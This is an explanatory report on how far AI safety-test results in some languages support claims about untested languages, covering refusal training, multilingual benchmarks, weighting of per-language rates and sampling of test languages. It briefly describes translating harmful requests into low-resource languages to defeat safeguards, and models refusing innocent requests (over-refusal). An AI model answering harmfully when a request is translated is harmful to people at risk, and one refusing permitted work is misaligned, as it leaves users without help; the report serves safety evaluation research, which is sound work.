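# Extrapolating AI Safety Results from Tested to Untested Languages

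## Safety tests, languages and the gap between them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models learn from text in many languages, so people can write to them in hundreds of languages, including some that the developers did not plan to support. Developers train the models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and both developers and outside researchers test how reliably the models refuse. Many of these tests cover one language, others cover a few or about ten, and very few cover several dozen. Extrapolation here means drawing a conclusion about a model's safety in languages that the tests did not cover.

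### How a model learns to refuse

A model acquires its languages and its safety behavior at different stages. During pretraining it learns to continue enormous quantities of text, and it picks up whatever languages that text contains. Safety training comes afterwards. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and adjust the model until it imitates the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, gives the quantity that this training makes as small as possible:

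L = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the request, yₜ is the t-th fragment of the target answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that fragment given everything before it. E is the average over the training pairs. According to earlier work that the paper cites, a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. But the average covers only the training pairs, so if the harmful requests among them are all in English, the formula does not directly determine how the model will respond to the same request in Javanese.

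A second stage, reinforcement learning, has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this reward for GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded earlier models for refusing when they should. For GPT-5, the reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets less than one that offers a harmless alternative. A safe response therefore need not be a refusal, and a tester has to check what the answer contains.

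In refusal training, models learn partly from the wording of requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace refusals to linguistic cues in the training requests. Some of these cues are harmless, so models also refuse innocent requests that contain them, a fault known as over-refusal. If refusals depend on such cues, it is unclear whether the cues still trigger refusals when the request is in another language.

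### How a test produces a number

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with typical steps, which government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other places ran together. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They translated these into nine languages, partly by machine, and had native speakers check the translations. They then gave the prompts to two models, and a third model and human annotators labeled the responses. The labels recorded whether each response was acceptable (safe and relevant) and, separately, whether it was a refusal (an explicit decision not to help).

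The main result of most such tests is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which has results in 59 languages, calls this the attack success rate. Anthropic reports the complement, a harmless response rate, for its Claude models.

The definitions differ as well as the names, which can greatly change the reported rate. Sometimes a model neither helps nor refuses but gives an off-target response, or deflection, often because it did not understand the request. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) labels deflections "invalid" and keeps them in the total. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats them as missing data. The choice hardly matters for a capable model, but it matters a great deal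 for Vicuna, an early open model. When Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna in Bengali, 23% of its responses were unsafe, 2% were safe and 75% were invalid. Its unsafe response rate is 23% if invalid responses stay in the total and 93% if they are treated as missing.

Labeling thousands of responses by hand in ten languages is expensive, so most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a request and a response and labels the response safe or unsafe. Deng and colleagues translated every response into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label the translation. In a pilot study, GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human evaluators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as the judge, and human annotators found its labels correct in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. A stronger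 model is not always a better judge. In the same study, ChatGPT's label was correct for 76 of 100 responses on which it and GPT-4 disagreed, mostly because GPT-4 had marked safe responses as unsafe.

### Resource tier, script and family

Researchers commonly group languages by three properties. The most important one in safety research is the resource tier, which is how much text and how many datasets and tools exist for a language. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known scheme. It sorted languages into six classes using the number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of raw text, and the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs. Labeled datasets are collections that people have annotated for some task.

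| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Abundant text and labeled data | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | Abundant text, less labeled data | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | Strong web presence, little labeled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labeled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
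| 1 | Some text, almost no labeled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 0 | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

A language's tier does not measure how many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One had two million Wikipedia articles and the other had 5,500. A language's tier can also change, and *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorted languages into the six classes again two years later.

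Deng and colleagues instead classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. They counted a language as high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource if it was between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it was below 0.1%. On this scheme Bengali is low-resource and Korean is medium-resource, while Joshi and colleagues put them in classes 3 and 4 respectively. A statement about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme it uses.

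A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. A family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European or Niger-Congo. The two groupings don't always match. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but use different scripts, while Italian and Vietnamese both use the Latin script but have no known common ancestor. Arabic and Amharic both belong to the Semitic branch of the Afro-Asiatic family, but the error rate was 7.8% for Arabic and 61% for Amharic in an experiment Joshi and colleagues cite on matching English sentences to their translations.

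### MultiJail and XSafety

Two datasets from 2023 shaped much of the later work. In a pilot, Deng and colleagues machine-translated 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages, ten from each of their tiers. ChatGPT's average unsafe response rate was about 11% in the high tier and 55% in the low tier. They then built MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of harmful requests published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315, and a second group checked a sample. The rates below are percentages for the plain requests, without added text meant to defeat the model's safeguards.

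| Language | Tier | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (reference) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | high | 2.22 | 3.49 |
| Italian | high | 2.86 | 2.54 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.94 | 4.76 |
| Arabic | medium | 6.03 | 3.49 |
| Korean | medium | 9.84 | 3.81 |
| Thai | medium | 18.10 | 5.08 |
| Bengali | low | 28.25 | 12.70 |
| Swahili | low | 7.94 | 6.35 |
| Javanese | low | 8.57 | 11.43 |

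ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers is 4.3% in the high-resource languages and 14.9% in the low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the averages are 3.6% and 10.2%. These figures are the source of the often-repeated finding that models answer unsafely about three times as often in low-resource languages. Each average covers three languages, and ChatGPT's low-resource average depends heavily on Bengali. Without Bengali it would be 8.3%, below the medium-resource average of 11.3%. Swahili, a low-resource language, has the same rate as Vietnamese, a high-resource one.

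XSafety, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, is larger and draws mostly on a Chinese benchmark. It holds 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. The team removed prompts tied to Chinese culture, translated the rest by machine and paid professional translators for two rounds of corrections. They chose languages with many speakers that current models could already handle: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. All four models tested did worse outside English. ChatGPT's unsafe response rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other languages. Across the four models, results were worst in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese, although Japanese is in Joshi and colleagues' top class for language resources. Wang and colleagues point instead to the models' own training data, in which even widely spoken languages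 can be scarce. Chinese, for instance, made up 0.13% of the pretraining text for Meta's LLaMA-2.

The two teams tested the same version of ChatGPT, and their datasets share four languages. Both teams found it safest in English, followed by Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The rates of unsafe responses differed between the datasets (for Chinese, 2.2% on MultiJail and 8.1% on XSafety), so the ranking seems more reliable than any single rate.

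All these figures are now out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares English prompts with a four-language set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores on both, and the models without perfect scores averaged only 0.03 points lower on the four-language set than in English (on a scale from 0 to 1). When Zhang and colleagues reran MultiJail on newer models, 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English.

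### Which languages researchers have studied

The evidence comes from few languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, drawn from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They excluded the 28% that did not concern safety. By their yearly counts, 169 of the remaining papers dealt with English alone and 49 with any other language. The gap grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

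They also looked at how the papers treat language. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they studied, so a reader could easily take their results to hold for language models in general. Every paper on other languages names them, but those languages mostly appear in papers that cover many at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, alongside some thirty others. Similarly, few developers that offer many languages report safety work in them.

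A later review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), examined 43 papers whose test datasets together cover 111 languages. Few of the datasets cover more than about two dozen languages. About 90% include a class 5 language, and under 8% include a class 0 language. Indo-European languages appear in 85%, while the Turkic, Dravidian and Uralic families each appear in fewer than 11%. The review calls the assumption that safety behavior generalizes from well-resourced languages to the rest "largely untested". *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, gives several reasons the assumption might fail, including uneven pretraining text and a shortage of native speakers' judgments of which answers are better.

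### The inference and its premises

People often extrapolate from tested to untested languages, sometimes optimistically and sometimes pessimistically. A developer who tests a model in a dozen languages, finds few unsafe answers and releases it worldwide is assuming that it will be similarly safe in other languages. Deng and colleagues extrapolated pessimistically when they concluded, from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content.

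Each case has a tested sample, meaning the languages in which someone ran the test, and a target population, meaning all the languages the claim has to cover. The argument from a result in the tested sample to the same result in the target population requires five premises.

1. The claim names its languages and their weighting. A speaker-weighted claim concerns the average over languages, with each counted by its number of speakers or users. A worst-language claim says that the unsafe response rate stays below some limit in every language covered. The same test results can support one and contradict the other.

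2. The tested sample represents the target population. Researchers tend to pick languages for which they can find translators, or which models already handle well, as the makers of XSafety did. The premise is that languages chosen in this way do not differ from the others in some respect that affects safety.

3. The conclusion takes account of variation between languages. More prompts per language give a more exact rate for each tested language. They say little about how far the next language might lie from the average, which depends on how much languages differ and on how many of them are in the sample.

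4. The score means the same thing in each language. A rate of 5% in Italian and 5% in Bengali should reflect the same behavior. That requires translated prompts that are equally harmful and equally clear, and a judge that is equally strict with both sets of answers. It also requires that deflections not pass for safety.

5. Something links the tested languages to the untested ones. The link could be a shared mechanism inside the model, so that a refusal learned in one language carries over to others, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Or it could be a proxy, some property that is cheap to measure in every language, such as how well the model understands it, and that predicts the unsafe response rate where nobody has measured it.

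## Which languages the claim covers and how they are weighted

A multilingual safety score depends on which languages it includes and how much each one counts. The "all languages" score in *AIR-BENCH Live* is a plain mean over four languages, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 for safety in English and 0.53 for all languages, a gap of 0.12. Without English, the mean falls to about 0.49 and the gap grows to 0.16.

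### The target population

The widest target population is all living languages. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164. A language with no first-language speakers still counts as living if a community identifies with it, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), which uses the same catalog. The list also includes sign languages, which users can't type to a chatbot. A developer who says a model is "safe in any language" is in effect making a claim about all of these languages, though few developers would knowingly defend a claim this wide.

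The claim could cover a narrower population, the languages in which people write to models. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, identified the language of 686,722 conversations that people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Copilot between April and September 2024. English dominated, most other languages, even Arabic, appeared less than a hundredth as often, and African languages were almost absent. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population that knows English. Use picked up only in languages where models scored above about 65% on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning.

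These figures come from regular users of one product, with at most 250 users per country, and models have since improved in many languages. Defining the population by current use can also exclude languages that people avoid because models handle them badly. A safety claim about current users would then go out of date once a better model attracted speakers of those languages.

A third option is to cover the languages that the model can process, whether or not anyone uses the model in them yet. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tried to find out which languages those are for five frontier models. They asked each model to list its supported languages, using 20 different wordings. After each answer, they had the model write a sentence in every language it listed and used GlotLID, a language-identification program, to check whether each sentence was in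 the intended language.

| Model | Listed at least once | Listed and confirmed at least once | Confirmed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

The models' lists of languages changed so much with the wording that they are a poor basis for a safety claim. English was the only language that Llama 4 Maverick listed every time. The lists were too long, since for three of the models more than a quarter of the languages failed the GlotLID check. Some of those failures may be GlotLID's errors, because it gave the exact expected label for only 81% of reference samples. The lists were also too short, since GPT-5.4 correctly translated a sentence from Acehnese, a language of Sumatra that was not on its confirmed list, and Llama 4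 Maverick translated Welsh correctly after responding that it could not write or speak it.

Meta publishes an official list of supported languages for Llama 4, although Mukherjee and colleagues remark that no major provider does so. *Model Cards & Prompt formats* names 12 languages, and the model card on NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct* page puts use in any other language out of scope. Yet Meta trained the Llama 4 models on text in 200 languages. A safety test in the 12 official languages would fully cover Meta's own claim about Llama 4 Maverick, but fewer than a tenth of the languages in which the model has been shown to write.

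For safety purposes, "can process" should probably mean "can understand". A model that reads a harmful request in Acehnese and answers it in English has still given a harmful answer, so a list based on the languages a model can write is likely to be too short. Testers also cannot rely on models to decline languages they handle poorly. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave the five models tasks in 203 languages and explicitly allowed them to say they could not do a task, the models usually attempted more than 94% of the tasks and often got them wrong.

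### From many rates to one number

Suppose the languages are settled and each has an unsafe response rate. There are several ways to reduce these rates to a single number. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, introduced a formula that covers a whole range of averages. They wanted to measure how well tools such as machine translation meet the world's demand for them, and they gave each language l a weight that depends on its number of speakers nₗ:

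wₗ = nₗ^τ / Σₖ nₖ^τ

The sum in the denominator runs over all the languages in the population, so the weights add up to 1. The exponent τ (tau) sets how much the number of speakers matters. At τ = 1 a language with ten times the speakers has ten times the weight, and at τ = 0 all languages weigh the same. Blasi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the quality of the technology in that language. Putting the unsafe response rate rₗ in that place gives an average rate for the model:

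R(τ) = Σₗ wₗ rₗ

R(1) is the speaker-weighted mean and R(0) is the unweighted mean. A worst-language claim uses the largest rₗ instead of an average. An intermediate option is the mean rₗ over the least safe tenth of languages, or over the tenth of speakers whose languages are least safe.

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose three languages have 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million speakers, and the model's unsafe response rates in them are 2%, 10% and 60%.

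| Summary | Weights of the three languages | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-weighted mean (τ = 1) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 3.2% |
| Intermediate (τ = 0.5) | 71%, 22%, 7% | 7.9% |
| Worst tenth of speakers | 1%, 90%, 9% | 14.4% |
| Unweighted mean (τ = 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 24% |
| Worst language | 0%, 0%, 100% | 60% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, but they lead to different priorities. If every speaker sent one harmful request, the model would give 20 million unsafe answers in the largest language, 10 million in the middle one and 6 million in the smallest. Halving the rate in the largest language, from 2% to 1%, would lower the speaker-weighted mean more than eliminating unsafe answers in the smallest. But eliminating them in the smallest would lower the unweighted mean sixty times as much as the halving would. Blasi and colleagues found a similar shift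 when they asked in which languages better technology would benefit the world most. The answer was Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at τ = 1, languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba at intermediate values, and very small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sami near τ = 0.

Tau controls how much small languages count, so a low τ is not necessarily the cautious setting. In the example, lowering τ raises the mean because the smallest language is also the least safe. If the rates were reversed, with 60% in the largest language and 2% in the smallest, the mean would fall from 55% at τ = 1 to 24% at τ = 0. Only the worst-language rate and the worst-tenth means are designed to measure the worst results.

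The choice of weights also determines how much of a claim rests on extrapolation. By Ethnologue's count, 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population. Testing only in those languages would cover more than half the weight in a speaker-weighted mean, but about 0.3% of the weight in an unweighted mean over all living languages, with the rest of each mean left to extrapolation.

### The case for the worst-off language

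Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, asked how to choose between two models when each is better in some languages. They found that researchers usually picked the model with the higher unweighted average and gave no reason for using that average. They proposed instead choosing the model with the highest accuracy in its worst language. If two models tie, the choice depends on their second-lowest accuracies, and so on. This rule is based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off.

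The two rules can favor different models. In one comparison that Choudhury and Deshpande reexamined, two models labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on in many languages. XLM-R had a slightly higher average score, 72.6 against 72.3 for MMTE, but its lowest score in any language was 15.9, against 43.1 for MMTE.

Applied to safety, the rule favors the model with the lowest worst-language rate. One argument for it, based on fairness, starts from a principle of Rawls's that if two models differ in only two languages, the one with the narrower gap between those languages is better. Together with some standard conditions on rational choice, this principle leads to the worst-off rule. A second argument doesn't depend on fairness. The worst-language rate is the highest average that any choice of weights could produce, reached when all the weight falls on that language. Someone who doesn't know the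 right weights, or expects them to change after release, can therefore use it as a guarantee.

The guarantee can come with a much higher average rate of unsafe responses. Suppose a second model has unsafe response rates of 30%, 10% and 50% in the three invented languages. It ranks above the first model under the Rawlsian rule, because its worst rate is 50% and the first model's is 60%. But its speaker-weighted mean is 28%, compared with 3.2% for the first model. It is hard to see why people who care about the number of users who get harmful answers should accept this trade.

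Another standard is equality between languages. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's error across languages. A model that answered 60% of harmful requests unsafely in every language would be perfectly fair by this definition. Equality is reasonable to want in addition to safety, but it can't replace a limit on the rate of unsafe answers.

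### Which weighting fits which harm

The appropriate weights depend largely on whether the person at risk can choose the language. Most ordinary users can't, or at least don't. Someone who asks about an overdose or an abusive partner writes in a language they know, so the model's behavior in other languages doesn't affect them. For harms of this kind, the natural quantity to estimate is the expected number of people harmed, so the weights should be proportional to numbers of people. Weighting by number of speakers is a first approximation, because it assumes that people send risky requests equally often in every language, which is probably false. In Daepp and Slaughter's data, for example, the share of users who mainly asked about health and other personal care was higher in richer countries.

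The number of people who speak a language is irrelevant for malicious users, because they can translate their requests with software. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that translating a harmful request into an underrepresented language can defeat safeguards built mainly for English. In the invented example, the speaker-weighted mean of 3.2% gives almost no information about such a user, who could choose the third language, where the rate is 60%. For serious misuse, where a single harmful answer could contribute to many deaths, a safety claim has to hold for the worst language.

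A language that the model barely understands, such as Bengali for Vicuna, should count for less, because harmful answers in it are less likely to be useful. But a user who can choose one language can also try several. If failures in the three languages were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 65%, slightly more than the worst-language rate. With 30 languages at 2% each, it would be 45%. Failures are unlikely to be independent, since a model that refuses a request in one language probably tends to refuse it in others, so the true chance should be lower. A persistent user may still succeed even when the worst-language rate for single requests is low.

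The mean over the worst tenth of languages suits neither case perfectly. Among 200 languages, it averages the worst 20. If the model always answered unsafely in one of them and did so 1% of the time in the other 19, the mean would be about 6%, which would hide the one language a malicious user needs. It is better for checking whether ordinary users in poorly served languages face much more risk than everyone else. One mistranslated test set also affects it less than it affects the maximum.

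The unweighted mean is harder to link to a specific harm, because it gives a language with a few hundred speakers the same weight as Mandarin. It is best suited to research, where someone studying whether refusals generally carry over to new languages can reasonably treat each language as one observation. Values of τ between 0 and 1 reflect a judgment about priorities rather than a count of people or languages, and a developer who uses one should explain why.

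### Objections

Languages with the same number of speakers can have different numbers of AI users. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimated that 9.9% of people used AI tools in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of the difference reflects income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, they still found use about 20% lower than expected in the low-resource-language countries, although the uncertainty is large. Internet access matters a great deal. In Zambia, 12% of people used AI, but 34% of those with an internet connection did, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025).

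This error would matter less for the smallest of the three invented languages than for the largest. If use of the model were half as common in the smallest language as in the others, the weighted mean would fall from 3.2% to 3.0%. If nobody used the model in that language, the mean would be 2.7%. These changes are small compared with the effect of choosing another τ. A developer with usage logs could calculate the mean once with speaker weights and once with user weights. A large difference would suggest that the result depends on who adopts the model next.

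Second languages also complicate the count. A person who speaks Wolof and French appears in the speaker totals of both languages but may write to chatbots only in French. Misra and colleagues note that reliable data on second-language speakers is often missing. Their own method classifies a country by its dominant national language, so it treats Benin, where the official language is French, as a high-resource-language country. For ordinary users, the right weight for a language is the number of people who write to the model in it, however many other languages they know. Being able to switch to English does not make bilingual people safe, because they have no way of knowing that the model refuses less reliably in their first language.

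Averages hide small communities, and counting users more accurately can't fix that. A language with 1% of the weight can't add more than one percentage point to the mean, however badly the model behaves in it. If a community of one million, among 8 billion people, received an unsafe answer to every harmful request, the speaker-weighted rate would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, also criticizes aggregate scores for this reason and measures disagreement between languages separately. The simplest remedy is to publish the rate for each tested language next to any average.

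Those rates also don't show differences within a language. Blasi and colleagues assumed that all speakers of a language understand and accept its standard form, which they acknowledged was an oversimplification. In their data on question answering, quality for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania was about 10% lower than for speakers in Kenya. A worst-language claim based on standard Swahili may not hold for every variety of Swahili.

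The most serious objection is that a worst-language claim over thousands of languages may be impossible to prove. A single bad result refutes it, but confirming it requires either testing every language or having a good reason to think the untested ones are no worse. The maximum is also sensitive to measurement error, because the language with the highest rate may be the one with the worst translations. Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining outlying languages before applying any rule and excluding them if the test is unreliable. In safety work, repeating an unreliable test seems better than excluding the language, since the outlier may be the failure the tester was looking for.

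One response is to limit the claim to fewer languages. Mukherjee and colleagues want providers to publish versioned lists of supported languages, with safety results for each, and to have models decline requests in other languages. A developer could test a worst-language claim over 30 or even 130 listed languages. The restriction would be hard to enforce, though, because the model would have to recognize when a request is in an unlisted language. When the same team gave the five models short texts in languages from their own confirmed lists, the models named the language correctly in only 56% to 74% of cases. The instructions asked for a two-letter code, which many languages don't have, so these scores may somewhat understate the models' ability. But if a model can't reliably apply the list, the list won't stop a malicious user from writing in an unlisted language.

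A developer could instead weaken the claim. It might say that at least 95% of the languages a model can process have rates below a limit, which a well-chosen sample can support statistically. Or it might report that it deliberately searched for the weakest language and found none above the limit. Neither statement guarantees safety against someone who finds an exception, and for severe misuse the developer would need protection that does not depend on the language of the request.

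## Choosing a sample of languages to test

Few testers have the resources to translate prompts and check answers in every language their claims cover. The conclusions they can draw about the rest depend on how they chose the languages they tested.

### Frames and samples

Linguists met this problem first, because nobody can check a statement about human language in 7,000 languages. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) borrow three terms from linguistics. The universe is everything the claim is about, or the target population. The frame is the list a tester can pick from, such as the languages they can hire translators for. The sample is the set the tester picks from the frame. Because no sampling method can pick a language outside the frame, extending a result from the frame to the rest of the target population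 takes a further argument.

A convenience sample consists of languages for which data or speakers are already available. It is cheap and can show that a problem exists, but not how common the problem is. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test by government institutes in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes wanted a mix of higher- and lower-resource languages, but they also had native speakers of all nine among them.

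Survey statisticians call a sample a probability sample if every language in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They can use those chances to work out how far the sample's average is likely to lie from the frame's average. Linguists use the same term for a sample whose languages are as independent of each other as possible. A purely random draw of 20 languages meets the statistical definition but can easily be lopsided, because the Niger-Congo family has more than 1,000 languages and Basque is the only member of its family.

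In a stratified sample, the tester sorts the sampling frame into strata, groups of languages that share a property such as resource tier, and then draws languages from each stratum. This ensures that every stratum appears in the sample, so the tester can compare them. If the draw within each stratum is random, the result is also a probability sample.

A variety sample aims to include as many different kinds of language as possible, even rare ones. It is useful for testing a claim against extreme cases. Because unusual languages make up a larger share of the sample than of the frame, the sample's average does not estimate the frame's average.

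### Related and neighboring languages

Spanish and Portuguese share much of their grammar because both descend from Latin. A linguist who counted them as two independent confirmations of a pattern would be counting the same inherited feature twice. Neighboring languages also borrow from each other. Linguists call this lack of independence between languages Galton's problem.

*Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2025) reports that, across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39. But languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania and the Americas. When Jäger separated differences between language families from differences within them, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. The overall correlation therefore reflected differences between families, which are far fewer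 than the languages sampled.

Relatedness also comes in degrees. In one model that Jäger uses, a trait drifts at random along the branches of a family tree while being pulled back toward a typical value. The expected similarity (covariance) of languages i and j is then

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (σ² / 2λ) · exp(−λ tᵢⱼ)

Here tᵢⱼ is the length of the path through the tree between the two languages, λ is the strength of the pull, and σ²/2λ is the variance of the trait in a single language. The similarity shrinks as the path grows, so a result in Spanish is better evidence about Portuguese than about Greek. A method that records only that all three are Indo-European misses this difference.

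Related languages share vocabulary and often a script, so a model may handle them similarly. Two of the three languages with the worst results on XSafety were Bengali and Hindi, which belong to the same branch of Indo-European, though this is only suggestive. A tester who finds low unsafe response rates in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French has probably learned less about Tamil than four separate results would suggest, and a margin of error that treats the four results as independent will be too narrow.

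*Phylogenetic typology* (2021) describes the classic remedy as taking one language from each family or branch. More recent work draws repeated stratified random samples, or keeps the related languages and uses a statistical model that adjusts for similarities within families. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes averages that account for genealogy, which a tester could use when a dataset already contains several closely related languages.

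### Unsupported claims of diversity

Many papers on language technology call their test languages "typologically diverse", meaning that the languages differ in structure. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, examined 110 papers that made this claim. The papers had no common definition. Many offered no justification, and the rest usually described the variety in a set of languages they had already picked. Four papers did not name their languages, and one used the term for a set of English, French and Spanish. The papers that named their languages used a median of 11, mostly the same ones. English, German, Russian and Finnish each appeared in more than half of the papers, but no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten.

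Datasets with more languages were not reliably more diverse. One had 25 languages, more than twice the median, but they were only about as different from each other as those in a typical dataset, because they included related languages such as English, German, Dutch, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

Ploeger and colleagues also showed how a skewed set of languages can inflate an average. They regrouped the results of XTREME-R, a popular collection of tests, by whether languages inflect words with prefixes or suffixes. Most of its languages rely strongly on suffixes, and none relies strongly on prefixes. On a task of matching sentences to their translations, the model XLM-R averaged 77.3 over all languages but 64.9 when each type of inflection counted equally. Much of that drop comes from the only weakly prefixing language, which scored 31.3. On several other tasks, the two averages differed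 by less than two points. The distortion therefore varies by task, and a tester can't know its size without testing some of the missing kinds of language.

### Two algorithms for picking diverse languages

In the *Principled Framework*, Ploeger and colleagues measure how much languages differ before picking any. Their data come from Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties. A typical feature is whether the language has definite articles. They drop varieties with more than a quarter of the data missing, turn the features into zeros and ones, and calculate the distance between each pair of languages a and b:

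dist(a, b) = √[ (d / |S|) · Σ (a_f − b_f)² ]

The sum runs over S, the set of features f that Grambank records for both languages. The factor d / |S|, the total number of features divided by the number in S, scales the distance up to compensate for missing features.

Finding the best possible set of 20 languages would take far too long, so two algorithms, MaxSum and MaxMin, build a set one language at a time:

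1. Take the language with the largest total distance to all others in the frame.
2. Add the language farthest from it.
3. Score every remaining language by its distances to those already chosen. MaxSum adds these distances up, while MaxMin uses only the shortest.
4. Add the language with the highest score, and repeat step 3 until the sample is full.

Suppose the first two languages chosen, P and Q, are 10 units apart. Language R is 9.5 from P and 2 from Q, and language S is 5 from both. MaxSum adds R because its distances to P and Q total 11.5, compared with 10 for S, even though R closely resembles Q. MaxMin adds S because its nearest neighbor in the sample is 5 units away, while R's is only 2 away. MaxSum therefore collects extremes, as a variety sample should, while MaxMin spreads its choices out, which is closer to what linguists mean by a probability sample.

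Ploeger and colleagues compared both with a convenience sample of the 20 languages that appeared most often in the papers claiming diversity. Pairs of languages in the convenience sample matched on 69% of features on average, compared with 57% for MaxMin and 55% for MaxSum. Drawing languages at random from different families gave 65%, hardly better than the 66% for a purely random draw. For about a third of the languages in Grambank, the most similar language belongs to another family. Avoiding close relatives is still sensible, but languages from different families can be similar too.

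They then checked whether 20 languages could represent 1,506. The task was to assign each Bible verse to one of six topics. The figures are average accuracy in percent, and those for random draws are means over ten draws.

| Model | Convenience | Random | MaxSum | MaxMin | All 1,506 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 39.7 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R base | 56.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 |
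| XLM-R large | 59.7 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Glot500-m | 54.6 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

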